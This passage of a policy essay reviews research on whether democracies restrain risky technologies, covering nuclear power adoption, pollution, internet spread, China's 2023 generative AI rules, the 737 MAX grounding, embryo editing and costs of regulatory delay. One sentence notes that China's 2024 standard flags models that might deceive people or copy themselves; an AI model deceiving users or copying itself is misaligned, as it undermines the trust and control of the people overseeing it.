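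| Clulow and Reiner | 135, 1980–2020 | Nuclear power's share of electricity | Democratisation goes with a higher share in rich economies and a lower one in poorer economies |

### What a multinomial logit estimates

Neumann and colleagues sorted countries into those without nuclear power, those introducing it, and those already using it. They then used a multinomial logit, a regression for outcomes with three or more categories, to estimate how democracy changes the odds that a country is introducing nuclear power, or already using it, rather than having none. They also found that countries with nuclear warheads were more likely to keep using nuclear power.

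Three of the same researchers published a simpler analysis that shows how the method works. Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Power Worldwide*, sorted 177 countries by their position in 2017. There were 31 with a working reactor, 37 "potential newcomers" and 109 others. They converted the Freedom House ratings into a score *D* from 0 (least free) to 1 (most free), and estimated that

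ln(*P*ₙ ÷ *P*₀) = −0.264 − 2.512 × *D* + controls,

where *P*ₙ is the chance that a country is a potential newcomer and *P*₀ the chance that it has no nuclear power and no such plans.

Suppose a country with a score of 0.2 is equally likely to be in either group, so its odds of being a potential newcomer are 1. For an otherwise identical country with a score of 0.8, the odds are e^(−2.512 × 0.6), or about 0.22. About 18 in 100 such countries without reactors would therefore be potential newcomers, instead of 50. The estimate is statistically significant but imprecise. Its standard error of 0.855 gives a 95% confidence interval in which going from the bottom of the scale to the top divides the odds by between about 2 and 66.

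Democracies were, if anything, more likely to have working reactors already, but this could be due to chance (the coefficient on democracy was 2.671, with a standard error of 1.761).

"Potential newcomer" is also a broad category. A country qualified by signing a single agreement on nuclear cooperation, which takes little commitment. Only four of the 37 were building a plant, and many of the plans were vague or had lapsed. The larger study by Neumann and colleagues is better evidence on this point because, according to Brutschin and colleagues, it counts countries that were building plants.

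### Why two studies of first reactors disagree

Brutschin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the link Neumann and colleagues found between democracy and nuclear adoption might be spurious. First, the Soviet Union supplied reactors to its allies in COMECON, the economic bloc it led. Bulgaria and Hungary may have built reactors because Moscow offered them rather than because they were dictatorships. Second, democracy spread in the 1990s, just as the nuclear industry was running out of suitable new customers. Only three countries connected a first sizeable reactor between 1991 and 2010. A regression that omits both factors may wrongly attribute the slowdown to democracy.

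These explanations are plausible, but Brutschin and colleagues tested only part of them. Their regressions allow for changes over time, but none includes both COMECON membership and democracy. They relied on a measure of how closely each country's foreign policy matched that of the United States, which captures the Soviet alliance only indirectly.

The study included only countries that had an electricity grid above one gigawatt in 2017 and had stated some interest in nuclear power. Excluding tiny countries makes sense, since voter opposition isn't the reason a small island has no reactor. But requiring a stated interest could hide the effect of democracy if public opposition keeps some governments from ever proposing a plant. This problem is probably modest, because the 79 countries include Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, which never built a nuclear plant.

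The result also depends on which date counts as adoption. Romania began building its first reactor in 1982 under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and connected it to the grid in 1996 under an elected government, so a regression based on connection dates counts it as a democracy's reactor. When Brutschin and colleagues used connection dates, the coefficient on democracy was almost zero (−0.03). When they used the start of construction, it was −0.327, meaning that a country one standard deviation more democratic had about 28% lower odds of starting. This difference could be due to chance, since the 95% range runs from 53% lower to 11% higher. But the start of construction is closer to the political decision, and on that measure the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

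Electricity demand was a much stronger predictor. Rapid growth in demand raised the odds of connecting a first reactor more than tenfold, and heavy dependence on imported fuel roughly tripled them.

### Rich early adopters and poorer newcomers

Twelve countries had connected their first sizeable reactor to the grid by the end of 1969, according to Brutschin and colleagues' dates. Nine were democracies, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and India, and the other three were the Soviet Union, East Germany and Spain. Democracy did not prevent early adoption, although most of these democracies were also large industrial economies with growing demand for power.

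The four countries building their first nuclear plants in early 2020 were Bangladesh, Belarus, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, none of which Freedom House rated fully free. Many rich democracies could not be on this list because they had built their first reactors decades earlier. Comparing today's newcomers with countries that have never had reactors therefore leaves out most of the democracies that adopted nuclear power.

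Clulow and Reiner's results suggest that the effect of democracy may depend on wealth. They let the effect differ from country to country, then tested whether economic development explained the differences. They found the same pattern with every democracy index they used. However, a country can raise nuclear power's share of its electricity by closing coal plants, without building anything. Their data also start in 1980, after most nuclear countries had begun their first plant. The results are therefore better evidence of how countries use nuclear power than of whether they adopt it.

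Democracies with similar democracy scores can also have very different nuclear policies. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while Britain is building new ones, yet both score near the top of the usual indexes. Johnstone and Stirling (2015), in *Comparing Nuclear Power Trajectories in Germany and the UK*, look for an explanation in the different qualities of the two countries' democracies, which a single score can't capture.

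### Stopping a programme and staying out

Kim and colleagues distinguished the decision to halt a nuclear programme from the years a country then stayed out. For example, if a country proposed a plant in 1980, gave up the plan in 1985 and revived it in 2000, it halted once and stayed out for 15 years.

In a given year, the odds that a nuclear power programme was on hold were 2.9 times as high for democracies as for other countries, or 6.4 times with added controls for oil prices, fuel imports and other energy conditions. Comparing each country only with itself at other times (country fixed effects) lowered the ratio to about 1.1, with or without the added controls, and it was no longer statistically significant.

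They attribute this to how few countries change between democracy and autocracy, which gives the method little variation to use. Having so few changes would make the estimate less precise, but the error ranges are narrow enough to exclude the original ratios. Lasting differences between countries probably explain much of the original gap. Austria, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, for instance, are democracies that did not adopt nuclear power, but they are also rich and could use hydropower or wind instead.

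Democracy did not predict the decision to halt a programme, but a change of leader roughly doubled the odds of a halt. The result was similar when the change was limited to new leaders with a different base of support. This fits the idea that voters can stop a project by replacing the government, but the finding isn't specific to elections, because a coup can also bring in a leader with different supporters.

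The odds of halting were also two to three times as high in the year of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima accident and the two years after it. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2012 study by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that Chernobyl discouraged reactor construction less in highly authoritarian countries than in highly democratic ones. Brutschin and colleagues found no consistent effect of accidents on first reactors. Fuhrmann also included countries that already had reactors, so he could detect effects on expansion that a study of first reactors would miss.

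The Philippines became more democratic, changed its leader and saw a nuclear disaster abroad within about two months, which makes it hard to separate the effects of these events on its nuclear power program. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how Ferdinand Marcos's authoritarian government pushed through the Bataan nuclear plant in the 1970s while suppressing dissent. Marcos fell in February 1986, the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April, and the new government never started the finished plant.

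### Who owns the reactors?

Many of these decisions involved no private developer. Of the four newcomers in early 2020, three (Belarus, Bangladesh and Turkey) were buying reactors from Rosatom, a Russian state corporation. The fourth, the United Arab Emirates, had hired a company 51.1% owned by the South Korean government. Russia was lending Belarus and Bangladesh 90% of the cost. Rosatom's project in Turkey had a guaranteed price for half its electricity, roughly three times the average European wholesale price in 2019.

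In a project like this, the government decides whether to build, and often pays for the plant or guarantees its income. If democracy slows such a project, citizens have only had to restrain a public body, as in Austria and Sacramento, not a private company. The national studies may therefore overstate how far democracy would restrain a private firm. But a government might defend its own project harder than it would defend a private one.

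Private companies built reactors in some countries, notably the United States and Japan. But Brutschin, Kim, Sorge and their colleagues did not include ownership as a variable, so their results can't show whether democracies treat private nuclear companies differently from state ones.

### Accountability or cost?

Brutschin and colleagues come closest to measuring private decisions with their index of how far each country had opened its electricity market to competition. A rise of one standard deviation in the index cut the odds of connecting a first reactor by about half, though the estimate was only weakly significant. A company in a competitive market can't be sure that customers will cover the cost of a reactor over several decades. If it chooses a gas plant for that reason, the restraint comes from the market rather than from voters, regulators or courts.

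The timing also points to economics. Sorge and colleagues date the decline in new reactor construction to 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. Brutschin and colleagues write that by the 1980s, nuclear power had reached nearly every rich or Soviet-allied country where electricity demand had ever grown quickly. The main exceptions were fossil-fuel exporters such as Australia and Norway, and politically unstable Turkey.

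Autocracies can also fail to build nuclear plants for lack of money. Jordan, a monarchy, signed a nuclear agreement with Rosatom in 2014, but Russia did not offer substantial funds and the agreement ended without a plant.

Fuhrmann's result on Chernobyl is the best sign in this research that accountability also mattered. Governments everywhere learned of the accident, yet construction fell more in highly democratic countries. Cost alone doesn't obviously explain that difference, although these countries also differed from the others in their suppliers and their need for more power.

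The effects of cost and accountability are hard to separate because accountability can raise a developer's costs. After an accident, frightened voters may demand stricter safety rules, which make the next reactor more expensive. A utility that then cancels the reactor will cite the cost, even though public pressure caused part of the increase. Voters may also persuade a legislature to refuse a subsidy that developers need in order to build. To measure these effects, researchers would need the histories of individual projects, including who owned them, what they were expected to cost before the rules changed, and why their owners cancelled them.

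## Does regime type predict restraint in other technologies?

Nuclear reactors are few and often state-owned, so they provide little evidence about how democracies treat private firms. Pollution provides much more data, because every country produces it and private businesses cause a large share. Researchers have long studied whether democracies protect the environment better than autocracies. Their findings depend on the pollutant, the country's wealth and the aspect of democracy they measure.

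### Elections and civil society work in opposite directions

*Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between* (von Stein, 2020) measures elections and civil society separately, whereas most studies give each country a single score for democracy. Von Stein used one V-Dem index for how free and fair elections are and another for how freely civic groups can operate, both running from 0 to 1. She compared 142 to 160 countries, depending on the outcome, and controlled for income, trade and population density.

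She used logarithms of the environmental measures, so her coefficients convert to percentages. The coefficient for elections and greenhouse gases is 0.090, so a country with an election score of 1 emits about 9% more per head than a similar country with a score of 0 (e^0.090 ≈ 1.09). The table converts all her main estimates this way.

| Outcome | Elections, from 0 to 1 | Civil society, from 0 to 1 |
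|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases per head | +9% | −11% |
| Sulphur dioxide per head | +74% | −26% |
| Nitrogen oxides per head | +17% | −8% |
| Energy use per head | +29% | −16% |
| Share of energy from non-renewable sources | +12% | −7% |
| Share of land without protection | −29% | No clear link |

Countries with clean elections usually have a strong civil society too, so the two effects partly cancel out. A country that went from 0 to 1 on both measures would emit 2% to 3% less greenhouse gas but 30% more sulphur dioxide. When von Stein used the Polity index instead, more democratic countries did better on every outcome except sulphur dioxide, where she found no link. Some of those estimates could be due to chance.

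She argues that elections give citizens what they want, and poor voters may want growth more than clean air. In a second regression, she let the effect of elections vary with income. Her coefficients imply that cleaner elections go with more sulphur dioxide in most poor countries, but with less where income is above roughly $5,000 per person.

The effect of civil society depends on who organises, and manufacturers and their workers can use the freedom to organise just as environmentalists can. A stronger civil society is associated with lower greenhouse gas emissions where manufacturing makes up less than about 15% of the economy, and with higher emissions where it makes up more. The same may hold for risky technologies, since companies can lobby using the same freedoms that let campaigners expose them.

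*Effects of political institutions on air quality* (Bernauer and Koubi, 2009) is more favourable to democracy. It studied sulphur dioxide in the air of 107 cities in 42 countries from 1971 to 1996 and found that more democratic countries had cleaner air. Among democracies, presidential systems had cleaner air than parliamentary ones. The paper measured pollution in city air, whereas von Stein measured countries' emissions. Building taller chimneys or putting power stations outside the city makes city air cleaner without cutting emissions, and voters are more likely to notice cleaner air than lower emissions.

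State capacity matters too. Povitkina (2018), in *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change*, studied 144 countries and found that democracy was associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions only where corruption was low. Bernauer et al. (2025), in *Can democracy protect lower income countries from becoming pollution havens*, found that in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, trade and foreign investment raised emissions less where institutions were more democratic. The difference was about 0.14 tonnes of carbon dioxide per head, roughly 3% of the world average.

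None of this directly measures whether a government restrained a private developer. State-owned power stations also pollute, and a rich democracy can cut its own emissions by importing goods it used to make.

### How much democracies differ among themselves

The United States and Western Europe have often regulated the same product differently. Vogel (2012), in *The Politics of Precaution*, argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that the reverse has been true since. His 2012 summary of the book in *The Regulatory Review* cites American rules on new drugs, car emissions and ozone-depleting chemicals as examples from the earlier period. He attributes the reversal partly to public pressure.

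Vogel chose prominent cases, which might not be typical. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues therefore drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 distinct risks, which they had compiled from nearly 12,000 entries in published lists. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe regulated it more strictly, −1 if the United States did, and 0 for a tie.

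The average over the whole period was close to zero, with no statistically significant difference between Europe and the United States. Europe became slightly stricter after about 1990. On the less cautious of the two measures, the average rose by 0.12 between the first five years and the last five, equivalent to six of the 100 risks switching completely from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

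Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The most common pattern, covering 33 risks, was no difference in any year. For 12 of these, the team scored a tie by default because it had found no rules on either side. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a later reply to Vogel and his reviewers, states that only 5% of the risks showed the full reversal Vogel described.

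Random sampling describes regulation as a whole better, but it doesn't refute Vogel on the cases that matter most. Hammitt and colleagues gave every risk equal weight, so a minor workplace hazard counted as much as climate change. They also compared written rules without checking enforcement.

Both sides accept that stable democracies can differ sharply on a particular risk, which matters more for the question of regime type than their dispute does. Wiener and colleagues found that Europe became more cautious about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more cautious about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air and smoking. A democracy score can't explain these differences, just as it can't explain the differences between British and German nuclear policy.

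### How autocracies slowed the internet

Autocracies also hold technologies back, sometimes more than democracies do. Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, studied the spread of the internet from 1991 to 2001. In 2000, 12% of the population was online in the average democracy and 2% in the average autocracy. Wealth explains part of the gap, but among middle-income countries the figures were still 6% and 2%.

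Milner compared each country with itself over time and controlled for income, urbanization and the global spread of the internet. Across 168 countries, becoming a democracy was associated with about 54% more internet users per head. An earlier study by Pippa Norris found that the effect of democracy disappeared after controlling for social and economic conditions, but it looked at only a single year.

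The internet threatened autocrats because it let citizens read uncensored news and organise. Autocratic governments also had more ways to slow it down than democracies did. Jordan used taxes and its telephone monopoly to keep access so expensive that fewer than 30,000 people were online around 2000. China required internet companies to sign a pledge of "self-discipline" in 2002, and those that refused could lose their access. Some members of Turkey's parliament proposed a closed national network, but it lacked public support and the government rejected it.

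These autocracies restrained private internet companies, but they did so to protect the government from the public. China has since put more than a billion people online while controlling what they can read and say. An autocracy can therefore also accept a technology that threatens it if it can supervise the companies.

### What China requires before an AI service launches

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or help people mobilise, which covers most general chatbots, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials test the model themselves before accepting the registration, so in practice registration works like a licence.

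A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies have to test for, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights (including privacy) and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Its model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese history or politics. A national standard with similar requirements replaced this one in November 2025.

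The 2024 standard also directed companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but these dangers were not among the 31 risks to test for. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore run a dangerous model internally without this assessment, whereas California's law covers internal use.

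The rules appear to have constrained private companies. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until 31 August, when the government cleared the first group of services. Baidu may also have wanted time to improve a product that had disappointed investors. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, so the system slowed launches without stopping the industry.

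China has since regulated AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. A draft from December 2025 would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over when a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. It would also have required a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the *South China Morning Post* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents, which suggests that they changed their products in anticipation of the rules.

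These rules address some of the same harms as the American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. But Baidu's accountability to the Chinese regulator was not democratic, because the regulator answers to the Communist Party and voters cannot remove the officials who decide which risks it tests for.

### Who grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first

Two crashes of nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, the first in Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The morning after the second crash, China's aviation regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying their 96 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of the world's fleet, by 6 p.m. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that its review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded them the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

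Other democracies also acted before the United States, so the two-day difference doesn't clearly favour autocracy. Indonesia grounded its planes on 11 March, and Britain, Australia and the European Union followed on 12 March. All these governments had the same public information and the same authority over flights in their airspace.

Boeing's home country offers a better explanation than regime type. The FAA had certified the MAX and had let Boeing employees do much of the checking, so a grounding would imply that its own approval had been wrong. Boeing was also one of the country's largest exporters, and its chief executive called President Trump on 12 March to vouch for the plane's safety. China had no comparable stake in the company, was in a trade dispute with the United States, and was developing a competing airliner. It may still have acted mainly for safety, since the two crashes looked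 alike, but grounding the plane did less harm to its own interests.

China also kept the plane out of service for longer. The FAA cleared it to fly in November 2020, and the European regulator did so in January 2021. China lifted its order in December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023.

American institutions did more to make Boeing explain itself afterwards. A House committee obtained internal documents showing that employees had worried about the plane's design, and Congress tightened aircraft certification in December 2020. A ranking based only on who grounded the plane first would leave this out.

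### Embryo editing in China and the United States

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. China's guidelines had prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003 but set no penalty. Investigators said that He had avoided supervision, raised the money himself and used a forged ethics approval.

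The Chinese authorities acted only after the news broke abroad. *MIT Technology Review* revealed the project on 25 November, and *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the births, then deleted its article. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. He left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has specifically outlawed implanting edited embryos, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases.

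The United States has no law that specifically makes heritable editing a crime. It relies on a rider, a sentence in the annual budget that Congress first passed in December 2015 and had renewed every year through 2025. The rider forbids the Food and Drug Administration to acknowledge an application for a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Under federal drug law, a company must wait 30 days after the agency receives its application before it can begin a trial. Because the agency never officially receives these applications, the 30 days never start and the trials can never lawfully begin.

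This restricts the technology before it is used, and it applies to private companies whether or not they take federal money. But it would lapse if Congress left the sentence out of a budget, and it allows privately funded research on embryos that nobody implants. At least two start-ups, Preventive and the New York company Manhattan Genomics, entered the field in 2025. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy until research showed the method was safe. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that November that Preventive had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

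Regime type hardly predicts whether a country formally prohibits pregnancies with edited embryos. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found 75 countries that prohibited them, a few with exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed them. The 75 included governments of every kind. Comparing only China and the United States hides this, because China looks strict and the United States lenient. Regime type might still affect whether anyone enforces a prohibition or exposes a violation.

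### Digital rules in many countries

Two countries make a poor sample, but most cross-national studies of digital technology address other questions. The closest is Maati's conference paper *Internet privacy laws*, which compares online privacy laws in democracies and autocracies between 2000 and 2021. Similar shares of both passed such laws, but the laws in democracies gave people more protection.

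Maati found that the more democratic autocracies had better privacy laws, but that the degree of democracy made no difference among democracies. If other technologies follow this pattern, a study that assumes each extra point of democracy has the same effect will get the wrong answer. However, Maati compared what the laws say, and a dictatorship can pass a strict privacy law for companies without restricting what its police can read.

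Democracy at home also does not stop companies from selling risky technology abroad. *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Unver and Ertan, 2022) found that the United States and China each exported AI to both democracies and autocracies. More countries imported surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China.

*Autocratic Government Moderates the Relationship Between Culture and Legal Restriction* tested whether how much countries restrict their citizens by law is related to their wealth, share of people living in cities and collectivism (how much people put the group before the individual). It generally was in democracies but not in autocracies. This fits the idea that elected legislators respond more to the public, as well as von Stein's argument that elections produce strict rules only where people want them.

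### What a sound test would need

Researchers would learn more by following the same privately made product through many countries. They could record when the first credible warning became public and how many months each government took to impose a binding limit. They would then estimate

*T* = *b* × *D* + *c* × *W* + *k* × *K* + *h* × *H* + *p*,

where *T* is the number of months, *D* is democracy, *W* is wealth, *K* is state capacity and *H* is 1 if the manufacturer is based in the country and 0 otherwise. The last term, *p*, is different for each product, so that the study compares governments only with others facing the same product. A negative *b* would mean that democracies act faster than autocracies that are equally rich and capable. The 737 MAX shows why *H* is needed, since without it a study could mistake loyalty to a domestic manufacturer for an effect of democracy. Many governments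 would never act, so the researchers would use a method that counts them as still waiting instead of dropping them.

Democracy and wealth are hard to separate because they are correlated (0.43 in Milner's data and 0.61 in von Stein's). The most useful countries for separating them are exceptions such as India, a fairly poor democracy for most of its history, and the United Arab Emirates, a rich autocracy. State capacity needs its own measure, perhaps the number of trained inspectors, because a government with few inspectors will act slowly whether or not it is democratic. The few countries that changed regime while a product was on sale would also help.

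The products should come from a random sample of warnings, as Hammitt and colleagues sampled risks. For each limit, the researchers should record what danger it addressed and whether the government enforced it. Otherwise a ban on criticising the president would count the same as a ban on a poisonous drug. They should also record who prompted each decision, since a democracy might limit a product sooner because of a cautious scientist rather than pressure from voters.

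Thalidomide is a good first case because private companies offered it under several kinds of government. West Germany, a democracy, at first let the manufacturer sell it without a prescription. East Germany, a dictatorship with a similar medical tradition, refused to approve it, and so did the United States.

Nearly all the leading frontier AI developers are in the United States or China. With only one democracy and one autocracy to compare, researchers can't separate the effect of regime type from that of any other difference between the two countries. They could instead study how governments treat AI services from abroad. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered much the same chatbot around the world. Italy's privacy regulator ordered it blocked within days, and South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, while most other countries left it available.

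## When democracies hold a technology back, do they choose well?

Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot within days while most countries left it alone, and either response could have been a mistake. A government can allow a technology it should have stopped, known in drug regulation as a Type I error, or stop one it should have allowed, a Type II error. *Drug Evaluations*, a paper on American drug testing, argues that the FDA tries hard to avoid approving bad drugs but largely ignores the harm of refusing good ones.

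Counting errors doesn't show whether a government chose well, because one kind can cost far more than the other. Let *p* be the chance that a product is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do if so, and *B* the benefit it would bring if safe. Stopping it is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the government should stop any product with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If an agency stopped twenty products, each with a 15% chance of being dangerous, about seventeen of them would probably have been safe, but stopping each one would still have been the right decision.

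### Why nobody sees the victims of a refusal

People are more likely to blame the FDA for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one, because the victims of delay are harder to identify. Medical records can identify patients whose livers were damaged by an approved drug, but the deaths caused by delaying a drug that prevents heart attacks look like any other heart attack deaths.

Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), describes how this affected Congress. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that Congress had held too many hearings criticising drug approvals to count, but he could not find one in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. FDA staff told Seidman that the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972 because one official, who thought there were already enough drugs, could block them.

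It is usually hard to identify the people a refusal has harmed or saved, so officials get little blame for withholding something useful and little credit for preventing a disaster. The lack of blame encourages them to delay products that need permission. When a product can be sold until the government acts, as with asbestos, the lack of credit encourages them to do nothing.

### Germany's reactors

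Germany's government had recently extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors when the Fukushima accident began in March 2011. An estimated 250,000 people protested over the following weeks. The government took eight reactors offline almost immediately and by May had decided to close all seventeen by 2022. The decision constrained private companies, which wanted to keep running the plants and later won about €2.4 billion in compensation.

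*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost of closing the country's reactors. As Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and the limits of the grid. They then compared plants' output with the reactors closed, as happened, to what it would have been had the reactors kept running.

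Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The social cost was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) had put it at $12 billion in a working paper, so the estimate depends on the method.

Germany's emissions from electricity were falling during the phase-out, but they could have fallen faster with the reactors running. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) cite the fall when they call it misleading to say that the phase-out increased coal use and carbon emissions. Any estimate of a policy's effect has to compare it with something that did not happen, yet *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019), on the blog Energy Transition, dismisses the idea that Germany should have closed coal plants first as "revisionist history". A better objection is that Germans might have built fewer wind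 and solar farms if they had kept nuclear power. Deschenes says the result holds after allowing for faster investment in renewables, though nobody can be sure what a different government would have built.

The closures also reduced the risk of a nuclear accident. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion, about €180 billion. For the reduced risk to justify a cost of even €3 billion a year, the roughly ten German reactors closed by 2019 would have needed a combined 1 in 60 chance of causing such an accident each year, or about 1 in 600 per reactor. By 2011 the world's power reactors had had two accidents on that scale in over 14,000 reactor-years, or about one every 7,000 reactor-years. Closing the reactors before the coal plants therefore looks like a mistake, unless German reactors were more than ten times as dangerous as the world average or an accident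 there would have cost more than ten times as much as Fukushima.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people remembered the fear after Chernobyl, whereas nobody can easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

### Did the 1962 drug law cost more than it saved?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that American patients lost more than they gained when Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

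To test whether the law caused the fall, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962 as well. The United States also fell behind Britain, receiving 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

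To judge whether these drugs would have been useless, Peltzman looked at demand for new drugs before 1962. He reasoned that if false claims had misled doctors, demand for a new drug should have dropped as they gained experience with it, but it hardly did. He estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and about $50 million from weaker price competition. He put the savings on useless drugs at $100 million or more, then cut that by more than half because such drugs lose customers anyway. His estimate of the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

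Some of Peltzman's own evidence favors the law more than his conclusion did. Using the American Medical Association's reviews, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20%) as ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70 (about 10%). He did not accept this as a real decline because a difference that large had about a 7% chance of arising by luck. With so few drugs, the result is better read as weak evidence that the law did what Congress intended.

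Seidman describes how the FDA defended the law at Senate hearings in 1973. The agency said the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which was true, but Peltzman's equation accounted for that. It also said the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's idea of importance was subjective and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

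Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman said he was no pharmacologist, but he mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. In 1975 practolol's British manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes, so one of his few examples supported the FDA's caution. The 1973 paper also left out drug safety, which Peltzman covered separately in what Seidman calls a highly speculative analysis.

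The case against the FDA's delays is stronger than the case against the law. The United States was the 32nd country to approve the cancer drug adriamycin, the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *FDA Drug Approval* that approval took 20 months on average and that other countries had approved some important drugs faster. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had compared American and British drugs, proposed releasing some drugs earlier and monitoring patients afterwards, rather than repealing the law.

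### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years to a decade's delay.

Wesseler and Zilberman also calculated how large the perceived costs of Golden Rice would have to be to justify such a long delay. They used a real option model, which treats approval as a decision that a government can postpone but not easily reverse. In this model, waiting makes sense if the government might learn something that would change its mind. They found that the perceived costs would have to be at least $199 million a year, a figure separate from the cost of the delay itself. Since they thought the actual risks were much smaller, they took the figure as an indicator of the opposition's economic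 power.

The estimate of lost life years assumes that farmers could have grown the rice and that people would have eaten it. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that Golden Rice was not ready and that activists had caused little of the delay. In 2017, researchers in India reported that adding one version of the trait to a popular local variety had produced stunted plants with poor yields. Supplements and other foods can also supply vitamin A.

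In *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it* (2016), Wesseler and Zilberman stood by their conclusion, replying that alternatives would probably be expensive and that opposition to the technology was the main cause of the regulatory delay in India. Regulation probably slowed the work, since breeders need field trials to find and fix poor yields. But if the rice would have taken years to perfect anyway, regulation caused only part of the loss.

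### Leaded petrol and the false alarms

American limits on leaded petrol came decades late but were well worth their cost. In 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90%. It expected the rule to cost $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits of $7.8 billion, or about $13 for every dollar spent. Most of the expected benefit came from lower blood pressure in men, the least certain part of the estimate. Without the blood pressure benefit, the rule was still expected to return about $3 for every dollar, mainly from healthier children and lower car maintenance costs. The EPA was judging its own rule, but later research has strengthened the evidence that lead damages the heart and the brain.

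In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in gasoline to help refiners. Doctors, local officials and the press objected, and this public pressure helped persuade the EPA to tighten the limits instead.

These four cases are not a random sample, because economists tend to study restraint that looks wasteful, just as historians tend to study warnings that governments ignored. The European Environment Agency tried to correct for this in 2013 by examining 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. It found only four in which a government had regulated a risk that wasn't real. In most of the others, the danger was real, the science was unsettled or no government had acted. That suggests democracies seldom restrict something entirely harmless. But closing Germany's reactors was probably still the wrong choice, even though they carried some risk, because the alternative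 was worse.

### Should experts or the public decide?

The German case fits a theory that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out in *Laws of Fear* (2005). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and strong emotion makes them think about the outcome and ignore its probability.
2. Elected governments respond to these fears.
3. Regulation therefore follows vivid events more closely than it follows the number of lives at stake.
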